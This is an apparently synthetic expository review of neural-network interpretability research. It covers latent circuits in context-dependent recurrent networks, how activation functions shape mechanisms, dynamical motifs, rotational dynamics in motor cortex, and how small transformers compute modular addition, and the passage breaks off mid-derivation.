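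Separating motion from colour does not explain how the context cue chooses between them. For that, a researcher also needs the connections between the parts. Langdon and Engel (2025), in *Latent circuit inference from heterogeneous neural responses during cognitive tasks*, developed a method that looks for both together. They model the activity y of many neurons as a mixture of a few latent variables x, and require those variables to form a working circuit:

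y = Qx,

dx/dt = −x + f(wx + w_in·u),

z = w_out·x.

Here u is the input to the task, z is the response and f is a ReLU. Each column of the matrix Q is the pattern of activity across the neurons for one node of the small circuit, and the columns are perpendicular and of length 1. The method adjusts Q and the three sets of connections until Qx matches the recorded activity and z matches the correct response.

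The small circuit's connections should also be present in the large network. Suppose the large network obeys dy/dt = −y + f(Wy + W_in·u). Where every ReLU is switched on, f changes nothing and can be dropped. Substituting y = Qx and multiplying by Qᵀ, which undoes Q, gives

dx/dt = −x + (QᵀWQ)x + (QᵀW_in)u.

So w should equal QᵀWQ. In practice the two are only approximately equal, because the fit is imperfect and some ReLUs are off. Comparing them is still a real test, because the method never uses W.

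Langdon and Engel tried this on a network of 50 neurons that had learned the context-dependent task. Their circuit had eight nodes, two each for context, motion direction, colour and choice. It accounted for 96% of the variance in the network's activity, and the correlation between w and QᵀWQ was 0.89.

Each sensory node in the circuit excites the choice that goes with it. The motion-context node inhibits both colour nodes, and the colour-context node inhibits both motion nodes, so the irrelevant signal never reaches the choice.

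To confirm this, they changed the large network's connections. Changing the connection from node j to node i of the circuit by an amount δ corresponds to changing the weight from neuron l to neuron k by

δ · Qₖᵢ · Qₗⱼ.

This spreads one change over as many as 2,500 weights, in a pattern that inspecting neurons would not reveal. When Langdon and Engel used it to weaken the inhibition from motion context to the colour nodes, colour began to influence the network's decisions about motion. When they weakened the connection from red to the right-hand choice, the network chose right less often when judging colour. Both effects matched the eight-node circuit's predictions. This is better evidence than an ablation because it tests what a connection does as well as whether a part matters.

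They then trained 200 networks on the task. Repeated fits to the same network gave nearly the same circuit, with an average correlation of 0.98. The circuits of different networks fell into three groups, two of them lopsided, but all the circuits used inhibition to suppress the irrelevant signal.

The latent circuit's axes are perpendicular, but Saha and colleagues found that no rotation separated motion from colour. The networks used different activation functions, and the tests also had different criteria. In the latent circuit, motion and colour both feed the same choice nodes, whereas a double dissociation requires a subspace that is necessary for one decision but not the other.

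Langdon and Engel also applied the method to recordings of several hundred prefrontal neurons in each of two monkeys. Earlier analyses of the same recordings had shown little suppression of the irrelevant signal. With the latent circuit, they found clear suppression, which was weaker on trials where the monkey made a mistake. When they forced the connections between nodes to zero, they found axes with much less suppression, so both kinds of axis exist in the data. They tested how each kind affected decisions in the artificial network. Pushing the activity along the latent circuit's motion axis shifted the network's decisions, while an equal push along an axis from a linear decoder had little effect.

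Nobody has tried that test on the monkeys' neurons. The circuit's axes covered only 11% of the variance in one monkey's neural activity and 7% in the other's. The rest may have nothing to do with the task, but results from artificial networks suggest caution in assuming so. *High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks* (2026) reports that finding the main low-dimensional pattern of activity was necessary but not sufficient for finding the circuit elements that most affected performance. The main pattern was causally important, but the networks' precision and ability to generalise depended partly on other connections. A latent circuit can therefore describe the main mechanism correctly and still leave out connections that affect performance.

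### How the activation function changes the circuit

Saha and colleagues got sharply different results from softplus and tanh networks that had learned the same tasks. In *Single-unit activations confer inductive biases for emergent circuit solutions to cognitive tasks*, Tolmachev and Engel (2025) found that the choice of activation function can also change the mechanism.

They trained networks of 100 neurons with ReLU, tanh or a sigmoid (an S-shaped function that stays between 0 and 1). For each function, they trained 100 networks in which every neuron had to be either excitatory or inhibitory and 100 without that restriction. They then fitted latent circuits to the ten best networks of each kind on the context-dependent task. The fits accounted for 71–81% of the variance in the ReLU and sigmoid networks and about 90% in the tanh networks.

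The ReLU and sigmoid networks suppressed the irrelevant signal by inhibition, as Langdon and Engel had found. In the tanh networks, the context cue instead pushed the irrelevant sensory nodes into the flat part of the tanh curve, much as in the low-rank networks with subpopulations. Suppose the cue gives an irrelevant node an input of 3 and a relevant node an input of −1.5. A stimulus of strength 1 then raises the irrelevant node's activity only from 0.995 to 0.999, but raises the relevant node's from −0.91 to −0.46.

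These mechanisms give the same answers on familiar inputs but not on unusually strong ones. If context inhibits an irrelevant ReLU node by 1.2, a stimulus of 1 has no effect, but a stimulus of 2 produces an output of 0.8. An irrelevant tanh node would only move further along the flat part of its curve, where its output barely changes. Tolmachev and Engel therefore predicted that irrelevant stimuli stronger than any in training would cause errors in the ReLU networks but not the tanh networks, and simulations confirmed this. People are also sensitive to strong irrelevant stimuli, such as when they have to name the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour. This is one reason Tolmachev and Engel doubt that tanh networks are good models of the brain.

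So a list of subspaces for motion, colour and context would not distinguish the two mechanisms, because both kinds of network have all of them. The result also poses a problem for a strong version of the population view, which holds that single neurons hardly matter to the explanation, because the population-level mechanism here depends on the shape of each neuron's response curve.

### Dynamical motifs

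A test for double dissociation between tasks assumes that each task has its own part. Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024), in *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, trained networks on 15 tasks, closely related to the set that Saha and colleagues used, and found that related tasks share parts instead. The shared parts are dynamical motifs rather than neurons or directions. A dynamical motif is a pattern of movement through state space, organised around a set of fixed points, that carries out one step of a computation.

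For example, in the task MemoryPro, the network receives a stimulus in some direction, stores the direction and later responds in the same direction. Directions form a circle, and the network stores them on a ring attractor, a line attractor whose fixed points form a closed loop. During the memory period, the ring is perpendicular to the output weights, so the memory does not cause a response. When the signal to respond arrives, the ring tilts towards the output weights, and the network responds in the stored direction.

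To test whether this was one ring or two, Driscoll and colleagues gave the network inputs in between those of the two periods,

u = (1 − α)·u_memory + α·u_response,

and located the fixed points as α went from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05. There was a ring at every step, and it moved smoothly, so they counted it as one motif. They used the same method to compare tasks. MemoryAnti requires a response in the opposite direction to the stimulus, and it used the same ring as MemoryPro, but the activity entered the ring at the opposite point. For another pair of tasks, DelayAnti and ReactPro, the relevant fixed point jumped part of the way along, which suggested separate motifs.

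Driscoll and colleagues found that noiseless networks nearly ten times larger also shared motifs, which suggests that the sharing isn't caused by a shortage of neurons.

In softplus networks, the motifs corresponded to clusters of neurons. Silencing the cluster for delayed responses harmed only the tasks that needed a delayed response, and the ring no longer tilted properly. In tanh networks, Driscoll and colleagues inferred that similar clusters existed but were not aligned with individual neurons, and Saha and colleagues' rotations support this. The difference plausibly arises because training penalised activity and softplus neurons cannot have negative activity, which favours specialised neurons, much as in Dorrell and colleagues' energy argument.

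Networks could also reuse motifs to learn a new task. Driscoll and colleagues trained networks on only DelayAnti and MemoryPro, which between them contain the motifs that MemoryAnti needs. They then froze all the existing connections and trained only the input weights that signal the new task, one per neuron. These networks learned MemoryAnti about as quickly as networks that had already learned all 14 other tasks. Networks first trained on tasks without an opposite response learned it more slowly and less reliably.

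Motifs also explain why some double dissociations fail. Saha and colleagues compared DM1 with two variants, one that added a delay between the two stimuli and one that required the network to ignore a second set of stimuli. Even the best linear maps scored only about 0.05 for these pairs in softplus networks and nearly zero in tanh networks. Tasks that share a motif should fail together when a researcher removes it, so these low scores are not evidence against parts. A better test would try to separate one motif from another.

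A motif is a part in an important sense, since researchers can remove it and a network can reuse it. But an explanation of a ring attractor is also a population account, because it has to describe the way many neurons hold each other's activity in place. However, a jump between two sets of fixed points does not prove that the motifs are separate, since Driscoll and colleagues followed only the straight path between two inputs, and another path might connect the two sets smoothly. Fixed points are also a poor guide to computations that never settle, such as producing a rhythm, and none of the 15 tasks required one.

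### Whether the search creates the parts it finds

A linear map for 256 neurons has 65,536 adjustable entries, so Saha and colleagues used the context-dependent networks to test whether such a map could split any network in two. Random maps that stretched the space exactly as much as the learned ones, but in different directions, had an average index of 0.0009, compared with 0.26 for the learned maps. Maps trained on shuffled answers averaged 0.01. The failures on overlapping tasks also show that the method does not always find a dissociation.

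Selection may still have inflated the reported scores somewhat. The tanh networks' 0.47 is the best result across all the block sizes and condition numbers tried, and the training procedure kept whichever version of Q did best on an approximate measure of dissociation. But the overlapping tasks were also scored at their best settings and still came out near zero, so selection probably doesn't explain most of the effect.

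These controls work because the maps are linear. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, a sufficiently flexible nonlinear map can match any network to any algorithm. To test a match, they replace the coordinates that supposedly hold one of the algorithm's variables with their values from another input, then check that the output changes as it would in the algorithm. With nonlinear maps, untrained language models passed this test every time on a task that requires identifying who receives something in a sentence. An untrained network has not learned a solution, but its activity contains enough information about the input for the map to solve the task itself. Using only linear maps avoids this problem but requires assuming that networks encode their variables linearly.

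A more serious limitation is that Saha and colleagues separated only two functions at a time. They reported results for three of the 55 possible pairs of the eleven tasks. A subspace that Anti needs and DM1 does not may be essential to several of the other nine tasks, so separating one pair does not show that the whole network divides into parts. They leave division into more than two functions as an open question.

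An index of 0.47 also doesn't show how much the parts overlap. It could result from intended losses of 60 points and an unintended loss of 13, which would mean the parts overlap. It could also result from intended losses of 47 points and no unintended loss, which would mean the parts are cleanly separated but don't include everything each task needs.

Saha and colleagues trained a change of coordinates, Q, on paraphrases, which share a meaning, and on sentences with the same grammatical structure but different words. They then checked whether a sentence's nearest neighbours in one subspace shared its grammar and those in the other shared its meaning. Each subspace's score was its advantage over the other at finding its own kind of match, as a fraction of its own accuracy. In GPT-2 XL, a language model from 2019, the grammar subspace scored 0 when Q was a permutation, 0.85 when it was a rotation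 and 0.95 when it was a linear map. The meaning subspace scored 0, 0.48 and 0.79.

These scores show that information about grammar and meaning is separable. But Saha and colleagues ran all their ablations on recurrent networks. They did not remove the grammar subspace from a language model to see whether it lost its grammar but kept its grasp of meaning, though they name this kind of experiment as a natural next step. Their own definition requires a double dissociation, which they have not yet shown in language models. Language models might not meet that requirement, because the regression directions in the context-dependent networks carried information that those networks did not need.

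### When no linear coordinates work

An index of zero would not be enough to show that a network has no parts in any linear coordinates, because the two functions might share a motif or the search might have missed the right map. To make a convincing case, one would have to show that the same search succeeds on a similar network and explain what the first network does instead.

Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) come close to testing this in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*. They trained GRUs to read up to nine symbols from a set of 30 and repeat them in order. They expected each position to have its own subspace. To find these subspaces, they learned a rotation and assigned each rotated axis to at most one position. They then replaced the contents of some subspaces with those from another sequence and checked whether the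 network repeated the edited sequence correctly. They also tried subspaces for pairs of neighbouring symbols and a third kind of edit, based on scale.

| Neurons in the GRU | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One subspace per position | 0% | 0% | 1% | 18% | 91% | 100% |
| One subspace per neighbouring pair | 1% | 1% | 54% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| One scale per position | 83% | 87% | 89% | 91% | 95% | 94% |

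Networks of every size repeated at least 95% of sequences correctly, but in the two smallest, almost no edit to a subspace worked. These networks store a symbol along the same direction wherever it occurs and use the size of the activity to mark its position. Similarly, the decimal number 0.372 stores three digits in one dimension. Changing the 7 to a 5 means adding (5 − 7) × 0.01, but no linear function of the number returns its middle digit. The GRU outputs the symbol with the largest scale, receives it back as its next input, and subtracts it to expose the symbol below. Csordás and colleagues call this layered storage an onion representation.

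Csordás and colleagues searched only for rotations, and in Saha and colleagues' context-dependent networks, a linear map can succeed where every rotation fails. But Csordás and colleagues also trained linear and nonlinear classifiers to read the whole sequence at once from the memory of the 64-neuron networks. These failed, while a classifier that removed one symbol after another was about 98% accurate. If some linear map had given each position its own subspace, the nonlinear classifier should have been able to use it. The search for subspaces worked on equally small networks that did not receive their own outputs as input, so size alone does not explain why the search failed here.

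These small networks are therefore a counterexample to claim 2. But they still have a short description and parts that a researcher can edit separately, so the component view could accommodate them by allowing nonlinear coordinates. Because of Sutter and colleagues' theorem, it would then need a restriction on the map other than linearity. The scale-based edit is restricted to a simple formula for how scale changes with position. For 64 neurons, it has about 2,200 adjustable numbers, roughly as many as a rotation in 64 dimensions.

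That edit also worked in the largest GRUs, where each position has its own subspace, so a successful edit does not prove that a description is the only correct one. Onion representations may also be rare, since they suit sequences that a network reads back in a fixed order, and the larger GRUs did not need them. Language models are much larger still but have far more to store in each layer, and Csordás and colleagues did not test whether language models use anything similar.

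## Rotating codes and what they explain

The smallest GRUs in the previous section marked a symbol's position by the size of the activity. A population can also mark position by an angle, with activity that stays roughly the same size and circles through state space. This pattern is known as rotational dynamics. Neuroscientists have reported it in the motor cortex, and trained recurrent networks produce it too. Several quite different mechanisms can produce the same circle, so rotation is weaker evidence for the population view than it seems, even though a single neuron cannot rotate.

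### Why a rotation needs two dimensions

Suppose the activity x of a population changes according to

dx/dt = Mx,

where M is a fixed matrix of influences between neurons. M is skew-symmetric if each influence is the exact opposite of the one in the other direction, so that Mᵢⱼ = −Mⱼᵢ. With two neurons, this gives

dx₁/dt = −ωx₂ and dx₂/dt = ωx₁.

Neuron 1 excites neuron 2, which inhibits neuron 1. The squared length of the state, x₁² + x₂², changes at the rate −2ωx₁x₂ + 2ωx₁x₂, which is zero. The state therefore stays at a constant distance r from the origin and circles it at ω radians per second. If it starts at (r, 0), then

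x₁ = r cos ωt and x₂ = r sin ωt.

At 2.5 turns per second and r = 1, neuron 1's activity falls from 1 to 0 in 100 milliseconds, reaches −1 at 200 and returns to 0 at 300. (Activity here is relative to a neuron's average, so it can be negative.) Neuron 2 shows the same wave 100 milliseconds later. Someone who recorded only neuron 1 and found it at zero could not tell whether it was about to fall or rise. Recording neuron 2 as well would distinguish the two cases, because its activity is 1 when neuron 1 is about to fall and −1 when neuron 1 is about to rise. In one dimension, the only skew-symmetric M is zero, so activity would never change.

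Other neurons can mix the two signals. A neuron that adds them peaks 50 milliseconds after neuron 1. Hundreds of neurons with different mixtures can therefore peak at many different times, even though two numbers determine all their activity.

After time t, the population's state is e^(Mt) times its starting state, where e^(Mt) is a rotation matrix. Rotation preserves the length of each state and the distance between any two, so states that were distinguishable at the start remain distinguishable later.

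### Circles in the motor cortex

In *Neural population dynamics during reaching*, Churchland, Cunningham and colleagues (2012) looked for this pattern in monkeys. Each monkey saw a target, waited for a signal and then reached for the target, in some sessions around barriers. The researchers recorded 469 single neurons in the motor and premotor cortex of four monkeys, and made 364 further recordings with electrode arrays in two of them. Each of the nine datasets covered between 27 and 108 kinds of reach.

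Single neurons were hard to interpret because many had firing rates that rose and fell more than once, and a neuron's preference among reaches during the wait was almost uncorrelated with its preference during the movement.

Churchland and colleagues developed a method called jPCA to look for rotations. It averages each neuron's activity over repetitions of the same reach, then subtracts the neuron's average over all reaches at each moment, which leaves only the differences between reaches. It then keeps the six directions in state space with the most variance. Within these, it finds the skew-symmetric matrix M that best predicts dx/dt from x and plots the activity in the plane where M produces the fastest rotation.

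In that plane, the activity turned in the same direction for every reach, even for reaches to opposite sides or along opposite curves. Its starting angle depended on the activity during the wait. The plane captured 28% of the variance on average, and two or three such planes together captured 50–70%. A skew-symmetric M predicted the changes in activity nearly as well as an unrestricted matrix did.

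The rotation explains the odd behaviour of single neurons. After half a turn, every state is on the opposite side of the circle, so the reach that excited a neuron most now excites it least. After a quarter turn, the neuron's old preference does not predict its new one.

The analysis covered only 200 milliseconds, though. In two monkeys whose reach speed the researchers controlled, the fitted rotation speeds were between 8.8 and 13.5 radians per second, so the activity turned about 100 to 155 degrees in that time. It turned slightly more slowly for fast reaches than for slow ones, but in larger circles.

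Churchland and colleagues also applied jPCA to simulated neurons tuned to the hand's velocity, others tuned to a mixture of position, velocity, acceleration and jerk, and recordings from the monkeys' muscles. None of these rotated consistently. However, the sum of a fast rotation and a slow one could reproduce a shoulder muscle's activity with a correlation of 0.97–0.99. This fit shows that rotations could drive the muscles, but the test is lenient because the researchers could choose five numbers for each reach, which were an amplitude and a phase for each rotation and a constant.

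### Circles from a sequence

If one neuron peaks a little after another, a plot of their joint activity traces a loop, moving out along the earlier neuron's axis, across towards the later neuron's axis and back to the origin. If they peak together, the plot moves out and back along a line. The activity of any population whose neurons fire in a consistent order will therefore trace loops, whatever produces the order.

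Lebedev, Ossadtchi and colleagues (2019), in *Analysis of neuronal ensemble activity reveals the pitfalls and shortcomings*, argued that the circles showed only that neurons peak in a consistent order. They took one of the 2012 datasets, with 218 neurons and 108 kinds of reach, and sorted the neurons by when they peaked. The order was similar across reaches. They then simulated 218 neurons with no connections and no relation to movement. In each reach, every neuron produced a single bump of activity of random height, one millisecond after the previous neuron. jPCA still found circles, provided that the whole sequence began 150 milliseconds later for half of the reaches. It found none when all the neurons peaked together.

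Needing that delay weakens the argument. Subtracting the average over reaches removes any sequence that is the same for every reach, so circles remain only if something varies between reaches. But Churchland and colleagues had aligned their recordings to the start of each movement, which makes a delay of 150 milliseconds unrealistic. Lebedev and colleagues also shuffled the real data so that each neuron kept its usual timing but its responses were assigned to the wrong reaches. The sequence survived, but the circles from standard jPCA disappeared, which they attributed to a numerical problem in the method. A simpler explanation is that the circles in the original data depended on how the neurons varied together across reaches, which a shared sequence does not explain.

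Lebedev and colleagues consider the subtraction itself arbitrary, and without it jPCA found circles in the shuffled data too. There is a justification for it, however. Suppose every reach c receives the same outside signal u(t), such as a command to start moving:

dx_c/dt = Mx_c + u(t).

The average over reaches obeys the same equation, so subtracting it from each reach cancels the signal u(t) and leaves dx/dt = Mx for the differences. This works only if the system is linear and u(t) is the same for every reach.

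They also showed that linear regression could turn the recordings into a figure of eight as easily as a circle, even for reaches left out of the fit. But the regression had 218 weights for each axis, one per neuron, and was fitted to a curve specified in advance. By contrast, jPCA fits a skew-symmetric matrix with 15 adjustable numbers, in six dimensions chosen without regard to rotation.

Kuzmina, Kriukov and Lebedev (2024), in *Neuronal travelling waves explain rotational dynamics in experimental datasets and modelling*, extended the argument to five datasets with 59 recordings. They described the sequence as a travelling wave, a bump of activity that passes through the neurons in the order in which they peak. They proved that such a wave is enough to make the activity during one reach rotate. For all reaches to rotate together, the differences between reaches must also be of the right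 kind. The wave model fitted every dataset well, including recordings in which earlier researchers had found no rotation, so a wave alone cannot explain why only some datasets show rotation.

Stricter controls partly support Churchland and colleagues. Kuzmina and colleagues report that the original shuffles could not rule out trivial rotations, but that a later method did. This method generates artificial data with the same covariances across neurons, times and reaches as the recordings, and the recordings rotate more than the artificial data. However, the artificial data do not preserve which neurons lead and which follow, so neurons firing in a consistent sequence could also pass this test.

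### Circles from feedback

Even if the circles reflect real dynamics, the motor cortex might not generate them by itself. In *Rotational dynamics in motor cortex are consistent with a feedback controller*, Kalidindi, Cross and colleagues (2021) trained networks to control a simulated arm with two joints and six muscles. The networks received the joint angles, joint velocities and muscle activity with a 50-millisecond delay. They were trained to return the hand after a force pushed it away in a posture task, and to reach for targets in another. Some networks had recurrent connections. Others had none, so their activity could change only when their input changed.

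The table gives the fraction of the variance in dx/dt that a pure rotation explained.

| Signal | Posture | Reaching |
|---|---|---|
| Network with recurrent connections | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| Network without recurrent connections | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| Simulated joint angles and velocities | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Simulated muscles | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Monkeys' motor cortex | 0.41 | Not recorded |
| Monkeys' somatosensory and parietal cortex | 0.49 | 0.51 (one somatosensory area) |

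Activity in the networks without recurrent connections still rotated. The rotation came from the arm, because a joint that swings out and back, like a pendulum, moves fastest about a quarter of a cycle before it reaches its largest displacement. When the hand had to follow a target moving at constant speed, the arm never swung back, and a rotation explained only 0.13 of the variance even in the recurrent network.

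The recurrent network in the posture task scored 0.55, while artificial data with matching covariances had a median score of 0.27. About half of the network's score therefore requires no special dynamics.

These results also show a gap in the 2012 controls. Churchland and colleagues' simulated neurons all combined position, velocity, acceleration and jerk in the same proportions, so their activity rose and fell together during a straight reach, and a plot of it could only trace a line. If some neurons had encoded mostly position and others mostly velocity, the population's activity could have rotated.

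Feedback from the arm probably doesn't fully explain the rotation in monkeys. Churchland and colleagues point out that the neural activity starts to rotate about 150 milliseconds before the hand moves. If the rotation only reflected the arm's movement, one would also expect it to speed up for faster reaches, and it did not.

Grasping is harder to reconcile with the idea that the motor cortex generally works by rotation. Suresh, Goodman and colleagues (2020), in *Neural population dynamics in motor cortex are different for reach and grasp*, recorded from monkeys that kept their arms still while a robot brought objects to their hands. Rotations were weak or absent, and even linear dynamics not restricted to rotation predicted the activity much less well than in reaching. To allow for nonlinear dynamics, the researchers used a method that infers latent dynamics and uses them to clean up noisy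 recordings. This raised the accuracy of movement reconstruction from 0.57 to 0.93 for reaching but barely improved it for grasping.

Suresh and colleagues also measured tangling, which is high when activity passes through nearly the same state twice but then moves in different directions. A system that follows its own fixed rule should have little tangling, because its current state determines where it goes next. During reaching, activity in the motor cortex was much less tangled than the arm's movements. During grasping, it was at least as tangled as the hand's movements and about as tangled as activity in the somatosensory cortex. They suggest that outside inputs may dominate during grasping, but they could not rule out dynamics with more dimensions than their samples of neurons could reveal.

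### Rotations that carry memories forward

Researchers have asked what purpose rotations serve in artificial networks. *Geometry of naturalistic object representations in recurrent neural network models* (Lei, Ito and Bashivan, 2024) studies recurrent networks trained on N-back tasks. The network sees a series of six objects and must decide whether each one has the same location, identity or category as the object one, two or three places earlier. It must therefore store each new object without overwriting the previous ones. The networks were over 90% accurate on familiar objects shown from new angles.

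An engineer might solve this with a shift register, a row of slots in which every item moves along one place at each step. With three slots, the state goes from (a, 0, 0) to (b, a, 0) to (c, b, a). The shift turns (x₁, x₂, x₃) into (x₃, x₁, x₂), which is a rotation of the space by 120 degrees around its diagonal. This frees the first slot for the next object and leaves the stored ones intact. But a rotation erases nothing, so after three steps it would bring a back to the first slot, where a would collide with a new object. The network needs another operation to erase a.

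Lei and colleagues found something close to this. They trained linear decoders to read an object's properties from the network's activity when the object appeared. The decoders worked equally well on later objects when those appeared, so every new object enters the same subspace. They worked poorly on the same object a step or more later, so the subspace that holds an object depends on how long ago it appeared.

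The researchers then calculated the rotation that best turned the decoders for one step into those for the next. The decoders still worked well when the researchers replaced one object's rotation with that of another object of the same age, but failed when they used the same object's rotation from the following step. This held for plain recurrent networks, GRUs and LSTMs.

The network can apply the same rule at every step even though a rotation fitted to one step fails on the next. In the shift register, one fixed matrix moves items from slot 1 to slot 2 and from slot 2 to slot 3, but a rotation fitted only to the first move contains no information about what happens to items in slot 2.

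The good fit of a rotation at each step is also weaker evidence than it seems. The decoders distinguish only four locations in a space of 256 or 512 dimensions. If the four decoders form roughly the same shape at every step, some rotation will align them. The successful swap between objects is more informative because the fitting procedure did not guarantee it.

All of these swaps changed only the researchers' decoders. In a separate test, Lei and colleagues pushed the network's state across the boundary that a decoder used to tell two values of a property apart, and the network became much less likely to report a match. So the network uses the information in these subspaces, but the test does not show that it needs the rotation.

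Some rotations in trained networks may have no such purpose. *A geometric framework for understanding dynamic information integration in context-dependent computation* describes a network with strong rotations during a delay and, in line with Lebedev and colleagues, calls them a "by-product" of neurons firing in sequence.

### Adding by turning

At least one kind of network uses an angle to do arithmetic. *Phase codes emerge in recurrent neural networks optimized for modular arithmetic* (2025) describes networks of 100 units that receive three numbers, each 0, 1 or 2, as brief pulses at unpredictable times. Each network has to output +1 if the sum of the numbers is divisible by 3 and −1 otherwise.

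In some trained networks, the activity circles continuously, and each pulse moves it forwards or backwards along the circle. The phase is the activity's position on the circle relative to where it would have been without any pulses. In an idealised version, the number n advances the phase by n × 120 degrees, so multiples of 3 produce full turns and leave the phase unchanged. The sum 2 + 2 + 2 advances it by 720 degrees, or two full turns, which returns it to zero, and the network should answer +1. The sum 1 + 2 + 1 advances it by 480 degrees and leaves it at 120.

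To test this account, the researchers injected pulses at every point of the cycle. Each number shifted the activity by nearly the same amount wherever it was in the cycle. The sum of the average shifts predicted where trials would end. These endpoints formed three clusters, corresponding to remainders of 0, 1 and 2. This kind of phase code would not work if the shift depended strongly on the current phase, because the total would depend on when the pulses arrived.

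The task does not force this solution on a network. The researchers trained 90 networks with different activation functions, time constants, noise levels and starting weights, and only a subset used phase codes. One network had stationary attractors arranged in a hexagon, and each pulse moved the activity clockwise from one to another. Others used a grid or a line of attractors. The hexagon network also adds by moving around a loop, but its activity stands still between pulses. So the circular arrangement does the work of discarding multiples of 3, and the constant turning is optional. (Networks with no recurrence at all can also learn modular addition.)

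### What a rotation cannot do

A rotation preserves all distances, so it keeps information and cannot discard any. If two inputs have the same correct answer, a rotation leaves their representations as far apart as before. The readout can be insensitive to that difference, or the network can shrink it with an operation other than a rotation.

Pellegrino and Chadwick (2025) measured such shrinking in *RNNs perform task computations by dynamically warping neural representations*. Suppose an input depends on a quantity κ, such as the strength of a motion signal. A small change in κ moves the network's state x at time t by an amount proportional to a = ∂x/∂κ. The squared length of a measures how sensitive the state is to κ. Under pure rotation, a obeys the same equation as x once the input has ended, so its length stays constant. If its length changes, the network is stretching or compressing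 its representation of κ, which Pellegrino and Chadwick call warping.

A network was trained to judge whichever of two noisy inputs the context made relevant. At first its state was about equally sensitive to both. By the time it had to answer, it was almost insensitive to the irrelevant input, and its representation of the relevant input had expanded around the boundary between the two answers.

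In another task, the network received two angles in succession and had to reproduce them in the same order after a delay. Two angles together specify a point on a torus, the surface of a doughnut, and the network's activity lay on one. Pellegrino and Chadwick examined whether the network recalled the angles by rotating the torus rigidly, so that each angle in turn lined up with the output weights, or by warping it, and found that it did both. The shape of the torus stayed stable during the delay. During recall, the angle being reproduced lined up with the output, while the representation of the other angle shrank. The representation of the second angle cannot have disappeared while the network reproduced the first, since the network still had to reproduce the second.

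The division of labour makes sense because storage should preserve distinctions, most of which an answer should discard. But Pellegrino and Chadwick did not test whether recall fails when the warping is blocked, and they note that networks with different connections can have the same geometry.

### How to tell the explanations apart

A rotation can therefore be a computation, a way of protecting memory or a by-product of timing, and a circular plot does not show which. The phase-code networks are the clearest case of computation, because the angle is the running total. In the N-back networks, rotation probably protects memories. In the motor cortex, a consistent sequence and feedback from the arm could each produce part of the pattern, and it is still unknown how much of it the cortex generates itself.

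The most direct test of where a rotation comes from is to push the activity a small distance δ within the plane and track how far it stays from its original course. If the population generates the rotation through its own connections, the difference after a time t is e^(Mt)δ, which keeps its size and rotates with the activity. If outside signals impose the sequence on neurons that have no such connections, the difference fades at the neurons' own rate. If the rotation depends on a loop through the arm, the difference fades and then partly returns after the feedback delay, unless the arm is held still. The motor cortex studies described here did not run this test. Kalidindi and colleagues disturbed the monkeys' arms, which changes the feedback and the cortex together.

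To find out what purpose a rotation serves, researchers have to stop it. In an artificial network, they can subtract the rotating part from the weights and leave the current state in place. If the rotation protects memories, the network should still remember a single object but confuse it with the next one. If the rotation is a by-product, performance should hardly change.

Whether a rotating plane counts as a component depends on the same kind of evidence. The plane is a subspace, so it fits claim 2, that parts appear after a linear change of coordinates. Its axes are not parts, because they are chosen arbitrarily and neither produces the rotation alone. In the two-neuron example, x₁ stops moving if a researcher holds x₂ at zero. But jPCA always divides six dimensions into three planes, because every skew-symmetric matrix splits this way. Finding the planes is therefore not evidence that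 each has a function.

The usual test, double dissociation, could also miss real parts here. In the shift register, an object must pass through slots 1 and 2 before it reaches slot 3. Removing slot 3 would harm only the 3-back task, but removing slot 1 would harm all three tasks. No pair of slots would therefore pass double dissociation, which requires each removal to harm only one task, even though the slots have separate functions. A fairer test would remove a slot for one time step, which should erase only the object in it at that moment.

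## Modular addition: many neurons computing one integral

The squaring layer in the first section was an invented example of a computation that has a short description but no small set of parts. Small transformers trained to add numbers provide a real example, and researchers have worked out most of how it works.

The task is to compute (a + b) mod p, the remainder after dividing a + b by a fixed number p. On a clock face p is 12, so 9 + 5 = 2. The network receives two numbers between 0 and p − 1, scores every possible answer c, and outputs the one with the highest score. Each number enters as an arbitrary symbol, so the network has to learn that 8 comes after 7.

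### The clock and the pizza

In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues found that a one-layer transformer had learned to place the numbers on circles. It represents a number a by the point (cos ka, sin ka), where k = 2πf/p and the frequency f is a whole number. In their account, the network multiplies the coordinates of the points for a and b to get the cosine and sine of k(a + b), like turning a clock hand by one angle and then by another. It then gives each possible answer c the score cos(k(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is correct. Researchers call this the clock algorithm.

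Later that year, Ziqian Zhong and colleagues described a different method, the pizza algorithm, in transformers whose attention weights are constant. These networks average the two points. If a is at 40 degrees and b is at 100, their average lies at an angle of 70 degrees, and doubling that angle gives 140, the sum of the original two. In general, the average is the point on the circle at angle k(a + b)/2, scaled by cos(k(a − b)/2).

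When this factor is negative, the average points the opposite way, but doubling turns the extra 180 degrees into a full turn, so the doubled angle is the same. But when a and b are on opposite sides of the circle, the average is close to the centre and has almost no direction to double.

Both groups established what the MLP computes by running it on every input, but neither explained how it computes this. In the pizza algorithm, the MLP has to double an angle, and it is not obvious how ReLU neurons could do that.

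### From single neurons to an integral

Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, studied a pizza network with p = 59 and 512 ReLU neurons. It had trained on 80% of the 3,481 possible pairs and answered all of them correctly. The network used the four frequencies 12, 18, 21 and 22. For most neurons, one frequency accounted for more than 96% of the variance in the neuron's input, and one accounted for more than 98% of the variance in its output weights. These two frequencies were almost always the same, so the neurons fell into four groups.

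Neurons within a group differ mainly in their phase, φ. Apart from its scale, a neuron's input is

cos(k(a − b)/2) · cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ).

After the ReLU, the neuron adds to the score of each answer c in proportion to cos(kc + 2φ), so its output phase is twice its input phase. In the group for frequency 12, this relation held with an R² above 0.99. The doubling makes sense because a neuron that responds most when k(a + b)/2 is −φ should add most to the scores of answers for which kc is −2φ.

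The factor cos(k(a − b)/2) is the same for every neuron in the group, so it can be set aside for now. What remains of the group's score for c is

Σ wᵢ · ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φᵢ)] · cos(kc + 2φᵢ),

where wᵢ is the neuron's weight. The phases are spread around the whole circle, so this sum approximates an integral over φ, just as a row of narrow rectangles approximates the area under a curve. Each neuron supplies one rectangle. Its phase fixes where the rectangle stands, its weight fixes the width, and the rest of its term is the height.

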